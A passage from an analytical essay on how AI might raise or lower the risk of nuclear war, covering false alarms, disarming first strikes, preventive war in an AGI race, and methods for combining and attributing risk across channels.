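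The information overload that Slovic and Lin warn about is dangerous even if AI doesn't make individual reports less reliable. If 50 reports arrive in an hour, one in ten is false, and a leader's staff can check only 40, then ten go unchecked and on average one of those is false. If AI raises the number of reports to 200 without changing the share that are false, 160 go unchecked and on average 16 of those are false. If AI also helps the staff check 190 an hour, the average number of unchecked false reports falls back to one. The net effect depends on how much governments use AI to check information, how much they and their enemies use it to produce information, and how reliable the checks are.

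The ship episode supports both sides of this argument. An AI tool produced the error, but people found it by checking the original intelligence, and they could have done so before any aircraft took off. Software that linked every claim in a report to its source would have made that check easier. It might also have made the report look even more trustworthy to officers who didn't follow the links.

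AI could also help leaders understand an opponent. In Payne's games, the models were generally good at predicting the other side's next move when there was no deadline, but they could be badly wrong under deadline pressure. In one game, Gemini wrote that an opponent's repeated bluffs might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but it forecast only a nuclear threat. The opponent launched a nuclear attack that same turn. If real AI advisers have the same weakness, they may earn a leader's trust in the slow early stages of a crisis and then fail when a mistake would do the most harm.

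Nazir and Imtiaz describe a proposed rule, "default-to-delay", that tries to avoid relying on the machine's judgment at such a moment. Unusual or doubtful data would automatically slow a nuclear command system down instead of raising an alert. The same rule could apply to intelligence reports, so that no unit could act on an AI-generated finding about a nuclear power until someone had checked the original evidence. That would probably have stopped the ship operation earlier, but the rule would be much harder to follow if leaders believed they could lose their nuclear forces by waiting.

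## Does AI make a first strike more likely?

A leader can also start a nuclear war on purpose, with accurate information and time to think. AI could give a leader a motive through two channels. In the second-strike channel, the leader believes AI makes it possible to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces. In the preventive-war channel, the leader fears a rival's lead in AI.

In the second-strike channel, the direct risk is

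probability of a disarming strike = chance that a state seems able to disarm a rival × chance that its leaders then attack

Specialists have written a lot about whether AI could disarm a nuclear state and much less about whether leaders would take the opportunity.

### Could AI find every submarine?

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who have written together on AI and deterrence, explained to 80,000 Hours that a state could take away a rival's second strike in three ways. It could destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences strong enough to stop the retaliation.

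Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* (2026) that AI could make it practical to destroy most of an arsenal and intercept whatever survives. The necessary technologies are already known, but they cost too much or take too long to build in the numbers required. AI that did most of the design and engineering work might cut those costs by orders of magnitude. Striking in peacetime would also make the attacker's task easier, because most nuclear forces sit at known bases and only a few submarines are at sea. In a scenario set between 2032 and 2038, Pimpale thinks only the United States or China could attempt this, and that it would take two to five years once one of them had a large enough lead in AI.

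Pimpale limits the analysis to technical feasibility and calls it qualitative, since much of the information needed for a calculation is secret. It therefore gives no value for either factor in the formula. The dates are also uncertain. Pimpale expects AI to complete software tasks of several days in the early 2030s, but AI models already often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. Even if the software is ready early, the hardware could be late, because, as Pimpale acknowledges, better AI eventually stops speeding up a programme that has to wait for physical experiments.

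Missile defence would have to improve the most. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale estimates that each has a 55 percent chance of success. If each aimed at a different warhead, they would stop about 24 on average. According to Winter-Levy, a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Submarines are also very hard to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies depend mainly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but Winter-Levy expects the defender to respond with decoys, jamming and better protection in its home waters. He cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who thinks missile submarines will probably remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

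The political scientist James Fearon argues more broadly, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that even a superintelligent system could not reliably estimate a disarming strike's chance of success. Such a strike consists of thousands of uncertain steps that must all go right on the first attempt, and nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The system also could not predict a choice that a general makes by privately tossing a coin. An attack on the enemy's command networks would probably disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. If AI ever made the oceans transparent, countries could move their submarines to large inland lakes, an idea Fearon credits to Andrew Lim. Russia has already responded similarly to American missile defence, by developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that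 such defences can't stop.

Pimpale agrees that defenders have many options, but thinks a state with much better AI could overcome each countermeasure faster than its rival could produce the next. The disagreement is therefore largely about relative speed. Suppose a new way of finding submarines appears every ten years and the defender needs one year to counter it, so the defender is vulnerable 10 percent of the time. If AI makes both sides five times faster, the defender is still vulnerable 10 percent of the time, because new methods appear every two years but each works for only about ten weeks. If only the attacker gets faster, new methods appear every two years and each still works for a year, so the defender is vulnerable half the time.

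An attacker also has to find all the submarines at once. Suppose a country has six at sea and the attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each one. If the searches succeed or fail independently, the chance of finding all six is 0.9 to the power of 6, or 53 percent. But if they all depend on one sensor that reveals either every submarine or none, the chance is 90 percent.

On average, 0.6 submarines escape whether the attacker uses independent searches or a single sensor, so the average doesn't show how the two differ. Independent searches that fail usually miss one submarine, while a failure of the single sensor misses all six. A defender can lower the attacker's chances by hiding its forces in different ways. If the defender also had mobile launchers, and finding all of them required a separate method with a 90 percent chance of working, the single-sensor attacker's chance of finding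 the whole force would fall from 90 to 81 percent.

### Would leaders take the opportunity?

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during the Cold War, which is a little evidence that being better able to find and destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons does not necessarily lead to a first strike. Between the 1960s and the 1980s there were periods when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale adds that a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might let the United States destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos.

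This suggests that leaders don't strike whenever the odds improve, but it is weak evidence about how they would behave with a much larger advantage. Even 20 years of such an advantage without an attack would rule out only an annual probability of attack above about 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. American leaders also never had good reason to think they could destroy every Soviet weapon.

Lalwani doubts that a president would simply accept an AI system's assessment of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Fearon likewise thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely, partly because nobody could test the plan and partly because few political goals would justify the risk. He is more worried about an intense crisis or the start of a war, when each side may fear that the other is about to strike.

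Pimpale suggests that if a state's ability to disarm its rival were public, the weaker state might give in without a war. Secrecy would make a surprise attack easier, but the weaker state would not know it had a reason to give in.

The defender's response could be more dangerous than the attacker's ambitions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes, as Geist and Lohn do, that even unjustified fear can make defending states quick to fire in a crisis.

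A rival's fear of a disarming strike could account for most of this channel's risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that some state becomes able to disarm a rival within ten years, and a 1 percent chance that its leaders would then do it. The direct risk is 0.1 percentage points. Suppose there is also a 40 percent chance that the rival comes to fear such a strike, rightly or wrongly, and adopts launch on warning, which adds 0.05 points a year to its risk of launching on a false alarm. Over ten years that adds 0.5 points if it happens, or 0.2 points on average. The indirect risk is then twice the direct one, and most of it could occur even if AI never helps anyone find submarines.

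### How much would an attacker have to gain?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses a simple model to compare a nuclear standoff with the race to build AGI. For the standoff, Tan calculates how valuable the prize would have to be before a first strike looked worthwhile to leaders.

Let V be the value of victory, I the cost of carrying out the attack, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and p the probability that it succeeds. An attacker gains V with probability p, suffers D with probability 1 − p, and pays I either way. The expected result is pV − (1 − p)D − I. A state that waits keeps the peace, which counts as zero. The two choices are equally good when V equals

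V* = (I + (1 − p)D)/p

The model's leader attacks if victory is worth more than this threshold. The table uses I = 1 and D = 1,000. Its last column adds an expected loss of 100 from waiting, which is not in Tan's formula. For example, a 10 percent chance that the enemy attacks first and causes damage of 1,000 would produce that loss. The loss reduces the formula's numerator by 100.

| Chance that the strike succeeds | Threshold if waiting is safe | Threshold if waiting has an expected cost of 100 |
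|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,002 | 802 |
| 90% | 112 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 11 | Below zero |

When waiting is safe, raising a first strike's chance of success from 50 to 99 percent makes the smallest prize that would justify it about 90 times smaller. A sensor that finds more submarines could therefore make an attack look worthwhile for much less. Resilient forces raise the threshold, and if retaliation were almost certain, practically no prize would be large enough.

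Doubt about the technology also restrains the attacker. Suppose engineers promise a 99 percent chance of success, but the leader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the system doesn't work at all. The leader's estimate of success is then 79 percent, and the threshold rises from 11 to about 264. This is why Fearon's point that nobody can test a disarming strike matters in practice.

The last column shows the effect of a one-in-ten chance of being attacked first. When a first strike has a 90 percent chance of success, this risk removes almost all the restraint. At 99 percent, the threshold is below zero, which means that the leader would attack even with nothing to gain. If both sides reasoned this way, each would have grounds to expect an attack, and the expected loss from waiting would rise further.

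The model's leaders care only about average outcomes and can put a value on losing cities. Real leaders may refuse to order a nuclear attack for moral reasons or may be unable to think in these terms. The formula also has no unit of time, so it can show that AI has made an attack more tempting, but not how many more attacks there would be each year.

### Why an AGI race may not frighten anyone into stopping

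In the nuclear formula, a larger disaster makes leaders more cautious. If D doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, the threshold for a strike with a 90 percent chance of success rises from 112 to 223. Tan argues that this restraint disappears in a race to build AGI.

Suppose that whoever deploys AGI first gets the whole prize if the system remains under human control, and that an uncontrolled AGI would ruin both countries equally. A state that holds back while its rival deploys gets no prize and still faces the same danger. The expected damage therefore appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. With a as the chance that the AGI stays under control, the threshold for deploying it is

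V* = I/a

With I = 1 and a = 0.5, the threshold is 2 whether the loss from the disaster is 1,000 or a million. Tan concludes that evidence of greater danger, such as a serious AI accident, would not by itself slow the race.

This result depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys. Tan acknowledges that a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reaches a different conclusion for the period before a race has begun, when both states can hold back. Cooperation can then be stable if the danger is greater than the advantage of going first. If the loss from disaster is set at 1,000, even a 10 percent chance that the rival would also hold back, leaving both countries safe, raises the threshold for deployment from 2 to 102. A government's estimate of whether its rival would hold back may therefore matter more than the size of the catastrophe.

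In Tan's model, racing states can choose only when to deploy AGI and can't attack each other, so the model doesn't measure the risk of war. It does give a reason why fear of a disaster might not slow the race, which would leave each side worrying about what the other would do with a lead.

### The case that a race invites attack

A state that expects to lose an AI race might decide that attacking its rival is safer than waiting. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two assumptions that advocates of an American race often make. The first is that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both as a reason to race should also expect rivals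 to consider an attack.

If a rival's superintelligence would make a country's nuclear deterrent useless, that country would have to act before the rival finished building it. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that an attack on the United States would risk nuclear retaliation. But an adversary might think it could keep the fighting limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. They also cite a war game about an AI race in which states that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

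They see only three ways to race without a significant risk of war. The rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then they wouldn't be racing and there would be little reason to race against them. The leading state might hide its progress, but a project this large would be hard to conceal. Or the rivals might think they could still win, but that requires a close race, which leaves little time for safety.

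The last condition may be too strict. A state that trails only slightly might not need to win. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China is unlikely to lose its power if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's. In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, the RAND researcher Karl Mueller writes that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, copy its work and then use the technology better. Attacking American laboratories would interfere with that plan.

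In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace, an arrangement they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises it as rivals responding to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The hope is that states, knowing this, will hold back. But the threat must be believable to work, and a believable threat to attack could itself lead to war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and reassurance instead.

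The policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks the usual arguments against such a war are weaker for AI, because the balance between rivals could change within weeks or months. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop ideas about deterrence and ways of talking to each other. In an AI race, leaders might believe they had little time left to act, even with incomplete information.

A promise from the leading state might not help much. As Delaney points out, the United States could tell China that it would never use superintelligence to overthrow the Chinese government, but a country with overwhelming power would no longer face much pressure to keep its word.

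### Reasons to doubt it

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why governments might not attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. An attack might fail to stop the rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless.

Some of these reasons could weaken quickly. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump saying in September 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", although a slogan like this doesn't prove that a leader expects superintelligence. They also point out that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

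Delaney observes that a state could enlarge its data centres and training runs gradually, without ever taking a step that seemed to justify an attack. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty may make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it may also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

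Fearon questions the motive for preventive war. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If AGI could not remove a rival's ability to destroy cities, the country that had it could not conquer that rival, even with enormous economic growth. China would then have much less reason to attack an American AI programme, and the United States would have less reason to race. Estimates for the second-strike and preventive-war channels therefore both depend partly on the same judgment about whether AI can defeat nuclear deterrence.

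Fearon's argument reduces the danger only if leaders accept it. Mueller argues that leaders who badly want to stop a rival must still conclude that fighting is better than the alternatives before they attack. Japan's decision to go to war in 1941 shows that a desperate government can reach this conclusion even when its prospects are poor.

The risk also depends on the kind of attack leaders choose, which could be anything from a cyberattack to missile strikes on data centres. Mueller thinks that the threat of nuclear or conventional retaliation may strongly discourage large attacks on American infrastructure, but that small or deniable attacks are much harder to deter. These smaller attacks are therefore the easiest to imagine, but they are also the least likely to lead directly to nuclear war.

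Taiwan complicates the estimate because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI industry for ordinary military reasons. Much of the risk of war over Taiwan belongs in the baseline, because China and the United States could fight over the island without any AI race.

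### From conditions to frequencies

Delaney is unusual in putting numbers on part of this channel. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. He gives a 60 percent chance that China, if it expected this, would interfere enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent for the whole sequence.

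This is the probability that interference works, not the probability of war. The more dangerous outcome, in which China interferes and the United States does not back down, has a probability of 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent, on the same figures. Most of these confrontations might involve only sabotage and cyberattacks, and the United States might continue its work in better-protected data centres. If one in 20 turned nuclear, an invented figure, the probability of nuclear war by this route would be about 0.8 percent.

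Delaney gives no period for the 17 percent figure, so an analyst can't convert it into an annual hazard. He treats the three judgments as largely independent, but also says that China is less likely to interfere if it expects the United States to escalate. If China acted only when it was confident the United States would back down, 17 percent would be too high.

Most other work on the subject gives conditions for attack or restraint without estimating how often those conditions will occur. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* offers a framework of variables that affect the danger. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the race as a game and finds that risks such as misuse or proliferation could create conditions for cooperation. Such a game can show what states with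 certain goals and beliefs would do, but not how likely real governments are to have those goals and beliefs.

History is not much help either. Mueller notes that governments have used or considered most of the same methods against countries developing nuclear weapons. For example, Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the case is a poor guide to what China or the United States would do to each other.

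The danger also probably varies over time. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, divides the race into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, only one has it, and both have it. The motive for a preventive attack is probably strongest when a rival is close to AGI. If that phase lasted two years out of 20, and the risk from this channel were 1 percent a year during it and zero otherwise, the average would be 0.1 percent a year. CNAS warns that the arrival of AGI may be neither sudden nor observable, so governments might not know which phase they were in.

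Preparation could reduce the odds of an attack before that phase arrives. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. Resilience would make an attack on the industry less likely to succeed, which lowers p in the threshold formula. The ability to counter a rival's AI would make losing the race less frightening, which lowers the expected cost of waiting. Both changes raise the threshold for an attack.

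A RAND study described in *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025) finds that the odds of a preventive attack are highest if leaders expect four things of advanced AI: explosive economic growth, a decisive military advantage, rapid change, and a lasting lead for whoever gets there first. Suppose a leader has a 50 percent chance of holding each belief. The chance of holding all four is about 6 percent if the beliefs are independent and 50 percent if they always occur together. They probably tend to occur together, because a leader who expects superintelligence soon has a reason to accept all of them. Clark sees a dilemma for government advisers, since keeping leaders ignorant of what powerful AI could do seems irresponsible, but convincing them of it could make an attack more likely.

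## How the channels are combined and which judgments decide the total

Analysts have put numbers on parts of the problem and given verdicts on most of the rest. The main attempts compare as follows.

| Work | What it covers | Result | How it combines the parts | Does it subtract AI's benefits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman | US-Russian crises, without AI | 0.02% to 0.5% a year | Multiplies four steps | Leaves out AI |
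| Barrett and colleagues | False alarms, without AI | Medians of 0.9% and 0.3% a year | Multiplies along each branch, then adds the branches | Leaves out AI |
| Baum and colleagues | 14 scenarios, without AI | No probabilities | Adds two products | Leaves out AI |
| Saltini and Pan | AI errors in nuclear command | A proposed ceiling of 1 in 10 million a year | Event trees, added over all initiating events | The method allows it |
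| Kempkey and colleagues | AI's effect on great-power war through smaller wars | Direction of change only | Multiplies within each of two models | Discusses them |
| Longterm Wiki | Autonomous weapons | 1% to 5% a year | Multiplies four steps, then repeats over incidents | No |
| Delaney | Part of the preventive-war channel | 25%, with no period | Multiplies three judgments | No |
| Aird and Aldred | 17 technologies | Grades from low to high | No rule | Mostly not |
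| The RAND study of six pathways | Six routes from AI to war | Each one unlikely | No rule | Gives no total |
| Rendall and colleagues | Routes from an AI race to war | Arguments | No rule | Lists them |
| *Against racing to AGI* | Preventive war and three other dangers | Arguments | No rule | Gives no total |
| Williams and colleagues | Nuclear catastrophe from any cause | 5% (experts) or 1% (superforecasters) by 2045 | Asks for the total directly | Includes them without separating them |

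Every estimate in the table leaves out AI, covers a single channel, or gives a total from which nobody has separated AI's effect. The works that cover several AI channels give no numbers.

An analyst who wants a total has to make new estimates for the channels, using one definition of nuclear war, and then choose a rule for combining them. The published numbers can't be added up because they refer to different outcomes over different periods, and some contradict each other. For example, Barrett and colleagues' higher median, for false alarms alone, is more than three times the hazard from all causes implied by the nuclear experts' median forecast.

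### When to add and when to multiply

If each channel could start a war without the others, the analyst adds their hazards. For example, if crises cause nuclear war at a rate of 0.15 percent a year and false alarms at 0.05 percent, the combined hazard is 0.2 percent a year.

Adding goes wrong with probabilities over longer periods, because it counts a future twice if either route would have led to war in it. The analyst should instead multiply the chances of escaping each route and subtract the result from 1:

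P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Lundgren's Cold War estimates for crises and mishaps, 14.3 and 34.9 percent, add up to 49.2 percent. His combined figure is 44.3 percent, almost exactly what the formula gives. For yearly probabilities below 1 percent, adding the estimates gives nearly the same result as the formula.

The formula also assumes that the channels are independent. Suppose each of five channels has a 10 percent chance of causing nuclear war within 20 years. If they are independent, the total is 41 percent. If they all depend on the same breakdown in relations between two countries and always occur together, the total is 10 percent. If at most one of them can occur, the total is 50 percent. Even accurate estimates for all five channels aren't enough to determine which total is right.

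Multiplication is the right rule when a war needs several things to happen in turn, as in the chain from a false alarm to a launch, and AI's effects on such a chain multiply too. If AI in early warning raises the hazard from false alarms by a factor of 1.25 and automated command raises it by a factor of 1.2, together they raise it by a factor of 1.5. Adding the two increases would give 1.45. The gap grows quickly with larger effects, since two doublings give a factor of 4 when multiplied and 3 when added.

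### What shared causes do to the total

If several channels could each start a war alone, a shared cause lowers the chance that at least one of them does, as in the example of the five channels. Within a chain, a shared cause raises the probability of the whole chain because it makes several steps more likely. International tension is the clearest example, since Baum and colleagues expect it to affect every term in their model. The numbers below are illustrative.

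| | Calm years | Tense years | Average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all years | 90% | 10% | |
| False alarms that reach leaders, per year | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Chance that leaders launch on one | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |
| Mistaken launches per year | 0.01% | 2.5% | 0.26% |

An analyst who multiplied the two averages, 0.14 by 0.59 percent, would get 0.08 percent a year, less than a third of the true figure. The National Academies recommend avoiding this mistake by conditioning each probability on the events it depends on. Once a false alarm has reached leaders, the chance that they launch is about 1.9 percent rather than 0.59, because more than a third of the alarms come in tense years. Multiplying 0.14 by 1.9 percent gives the right answer.

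Shorter decision time is a likely source of double counting, because it could affect several channels. Specialists asked about early warning might include its effect in their multiplier of 1.25, and specialists asked about automated command might include the same effect in their 1.2. If it contributes a factor of 1.1 to both, multiplying the two estimates counts it twice. Counting it once reduces the combined multiplier from 1.5 to 1.36.

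Kempkey and colleagues single out the spread of AI as a driver that an analyst could count more than once, but it also affects how uncertain the total is. Suppose there is an even chance that AI spreads fast, which doubles the risk that every channel adds, or that it hardly spreads and adds nothing. The average total stays the same, but the real total will be either twice the average or zero. An analyst who treated the channels as independent would find that high and low values mostly cancelled, and would be much too confident in a total near the average.

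Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, review how other dangerous industries handle such problems. They reject methods that only add up the failure probabilities of separate parts, because safety depends on how the parts interact. One tool they recommend is the Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event has a probability for every combination of the events that influence it. Decision time would appear once in the diagram, with arrows to false alarms and to crises, so the analyst would have to estimate its effect on each. They also describe copulas, functions that specify how strongly several uncertain quantities move together, but not why.

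These tools make assumptions about dependence visible, but they don't supply the missing numbers. A Bayesian network in which an event has five yes-or-no influences needs 32 probabilities for that event alone. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that large networks can be hard to build and that it is difficult to check whether the arrows between events are right.

### Why the shares can exceed 100 percent

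Suppose a forged video starts a crisis, an AI warning system then reports an attack that isn't happening, and leaders launch only because both things happened. Removing either one would have prevented the war, so disinformation and early warning each account for 100 percent of it, and their shares add up to 200 percent.

Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem, because most diseases have several causes. They use the attributable fraction, which Levine (2007), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, defines as

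AF = (P(D) − P(D | no exposure)) / P(D)

P(D) is the probability of the disease in the whole population over some period, and P(D | no exposure) is the probability among people not exposed to the cause. For nuclear war, D would be the war and the exposure would be one AI channel. Our World in Data's *Why isn’t it possible to sum up the death toll* (2023) gives an invented example in which removing either hepatitis C or smoking alone would prevent 60 percent of deaths. Removing both would prevent 80 percent, because some of the people who died needed both exposures to reach a fatal level of risk.

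When AI raises the risk at two steps of a chain, the shares of the increase attributed to each step can total more than 100 percent. Suppose the baseline hazard from false alarms is 0.05 percent a year. The multipliers of 1.25 for early warning and 1.2 for automated command raise it to 0.075 percent, so AI adds 0.025 points. Removing AI from early warning would lower the hazard by 0.015 points, or 60 percent of the increase. Removing it from command would lower the hazard by 0.0125 points, or 50 percent. The shares total 110 percent even though neither estimate is wrong.

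Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, propose dividing the total according to the order in which the causes act. If early warning comes first, it gets 0.0125 points and automated command gets the other 0.0125. In the opposite order, early warning gets 0.015 and automated command 0.010. The shares now add up to 100 percent but depend on the order. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* instead assigns weights to different combinations of causes so that the weights total 100 percent. That would suit the war that needed both a forged video and a false alarm, since the combination could have its own share.

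Levine raises the more basic objection that a fraction doesn't show how much risk a government could remove unless some real measure would remove the cause and change nothing else. A ban on AI in early warning would also end any filtering of false alarms by the AI, so it might reduce the risk by less than the fraction suggests. Better training for officers addresses the same channel but could have a quite different effect.

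She also points out that defining a cause more broadly increases the fraction attributed to it. Anyone could attribute all breast cancer to being over 15 without learning anything about what causes it. Similarly, if an analyst counts rule-based warning software as AI, AI's share of the risk from false alarms could rise sharply even though the risk itself hasn't changed.

### Five channels in one calculation

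The model below combines the rules. All its numbers are illustrative, but its total baseline of 0.25 percent a year is close to what the nuclear experts' median forecast implies.

| Route to nuclear war | Yearly hazard without AI | Effect of AI | Yearly hazard with AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 0.05% | Early warning ×1.25, automated command ×1.2 | 0.075% | 0.025 points |
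| Crises | 0.15% | Disinformation ×1.2 | 0.18% | 0.030 points |
| Deliberate first strikes | 0.05% | Weaker second-strike forces ×2 | 0.10% | 0.050 points |
| Preventive war over AI | 0 | 2% × 5% × 20% | 0.02% | 0.020 points |
| Total | 0.25% | | 0.375% | 0.125 points |

The preventive-war row starts with a 2 percent chance each year that leaders conclude a rival is about to gain a decisive lead in AI. If they do, there is a 5 percent chance that they attack, and if they attack, a 20 percent chance that the fighting turns nuclear. The model multiplies the probabilities within each row, then adds the results across rows. In total, AI raises the yearly hazard by half, which increases the probability of nuclear war within 20 years from 4.9 percent without AI to 7.2 percent with it.

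The rows can be compared only if they share one total. Suppose four research teams each studied one row and calculated AI's share of all nuclear risk as if the other three AI effects did not exist. The team working on first strikes would divide 0.05 by 0.30 and report 17 percent. The others would report 11, 9 and 7 percent, and the four shares would add up to 44 percent. In the full model, AI accounts for only 33 percent of the risk (0.125 out of 0.375). *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example of the same mismatch, in which two exposures have attributable fractions of 16.7 and 37.5 percent but together account for only about 44 percent of cases, although nobody has both exposures.

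The model also leaves out links between rows. For example, a state that fears for its retaliatory forces might adopt launch on warning or automation. If that fear also raised the hazard from false alarms by half, the first row would reach 0.1125 percent and AI's total effect would rise from 0.125 to about 0.163 percentage points.

Better warning could also affect two rows, this time by lowering the risk. *Out of the Loop Again* points out that a first strike is more likely to succeed if the victim's warning system misses it. A system that misses fewer attacks could therefore discourage a first strike. If AI in early warning has a multiplier of 0.8 instead of 1.25 and also cuts the first-strike hazard by a tenth, AI's total effect falls from 0.125 to 0.088 points.

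Enough such benefits could make the total negative. Suppose AI in early warning cuts the hazard from false alarms by 30 percent, better verification cuts the hazard from crises by 10 percent, and neither automated command nor weaker second-strike forces has any effect. These changes would remove 0.03 points while preventive war still added 0.02, so AI would make nuclear war slightly less likely overall. Rendall and colleagues mention possible benefits for the last row too, such as AI that helps states make binding commitments.

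### Changing one judgment at a time

Baum and colleagues recommend a sensitivity test, which means trying a range of values for any uncertain input to see how much the result changes. Researchers should study the input more carefully if the result changes a lot, since its exact value matters little otherwise.

The table shows AI's total effect when one input is divided or multiplied by three. For the multipliers, this change applies only to the amount above 1, so 1.2 becomes about 1.07 or 1.6.

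| Input changed | AI adds, if cut to a third | AI adds, if tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Automated command | 0.117 points | 0.150 points |
| Early warning | 0.115 points | 0.155 points |
| Any one preventive-war factor | 0.112 points | 0.165 points |
| Disinformation | 0.105 points | 0.185 points |
| Weaker second-strike forces | 0.092 points | 0.225 points |
| The whole baseline | 0.055 points | 0.335 points |
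| All three preventive-war factors together | 0.106 points | 0.645 points |

Tripling all three preventive-war factors raises them to 6, 15 and 60 percent. None of these is absurd for someone who expects a fierce race to superintelligence. Their product is 27 times the original, so the channel grows from 0.02 to 0.54 percent a year, and AI's total effect becomes about five times as large. Cutting all three factors to a third nearly eliminates the channel but lowers the total only to 0.106 percent a year, because the channel contributed so little originally.

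Changing three inputs at once is a harsher test than changing one. If the errors in the three factors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the typical error in their product would be about sevenfold instead of 27-fold. Multiplying the product by seven would raise AI's total effect to about 0.245, not far above the result of tripling the second-strike increase. But the errors may well be in the same direction. Someone who believes that AI will soon give its first owner a decisive military advantage has reason to raise at least the first two factors.

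The number of factors is also partly the analyst's choice. Someone could write the second-strike channel as a chain of three factors too. If each were three times too low, the channel would add 1.35 points instead of 0.05, more than preventive war. The National Academies warn of a related problem with very detailed scenarios, which become less likely with every added detail. Before comparing channels, an analyst should therefore check that the range for each whole channel is believable, however many steps it contains.

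A central estimate can also be far below the average. An analyst who thinks the low, original and tripled versions of preventive war are equally likely should expect AI to add about 0.29 points a year, the average of 0.106, 0.125 and 0.645. That is more than twice the original estimate, and most of it comes from the version in which all three judgments were too optimistic.

Some published tests are too narrow to reveal this. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates the related risk that states build nuclear weapons as AI changes how well they can hide the work. It assumes 0.05 attempts a year and reports that the results are stable if this rate changes by 20 percent in either direction. In the five-channel model, changing one preventive-war factor by 20 percent moves AI's total effect only between 0.121 and 0.129, but nobody knows that factor to within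 20 percent.

### Starting from a lower baseline

The superforecasters' median forecast implies a hazard of about 0.05 percent a year, a fifth of the baseline used so far. The next table scales down the three existing routes to match and leaves preventive war unchanged.

| AI adds, in points a year | Baseline 0.25% | Baseline 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Through false alarms | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Through crises | 0.030 | 0.006 |
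| Through deliberate first strikes | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Through preventive war | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Total | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Total if the preventive-war factors are all tripled | 0.645 | 0.561 |
| Total if they are all cut to a third | 0.106 | 0.022 |

With the lower baseline, AI adds only a third as many points but raises the total hazard by 82 percent instead of 50. Preventive war's share of AI's effect rises from a sixth to almost half. When the three factors are tripled, the choice of baseline makes little difference.

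This comparison probably treats preventive war as more independent of the baseline than it is. Someone who thinks nuclear war is very unlikely because leaders are careful should also doubt that one in five fights between nuclear powers would turn nuclear. If that chance fell from 20 percent to 4 percent, in line with the baseline, preventive war would add 0.004 points and AI's total effect would be 0.025 points. A disagreement about how cautious leaders are could then change every row by the same factor of five.

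### Which inputs have a record

The most influential inputs in the model are the baseline, the strength of the second-strike effect and the three preventive-war factors. None of them can be based on a usable record of how often the relevant event occurs.

The evidence on the baseline is 81 years without a nuclear war since 1945. At 95 percent confidence, that rules out only a hazard above about 3.6 percent a year, nearly ten times the model's total with AI. Baum and colleagues add that this record may understate the risk. A large enough nuclear war might leave nobody to study the question, so researchers can only look back on a history without one.

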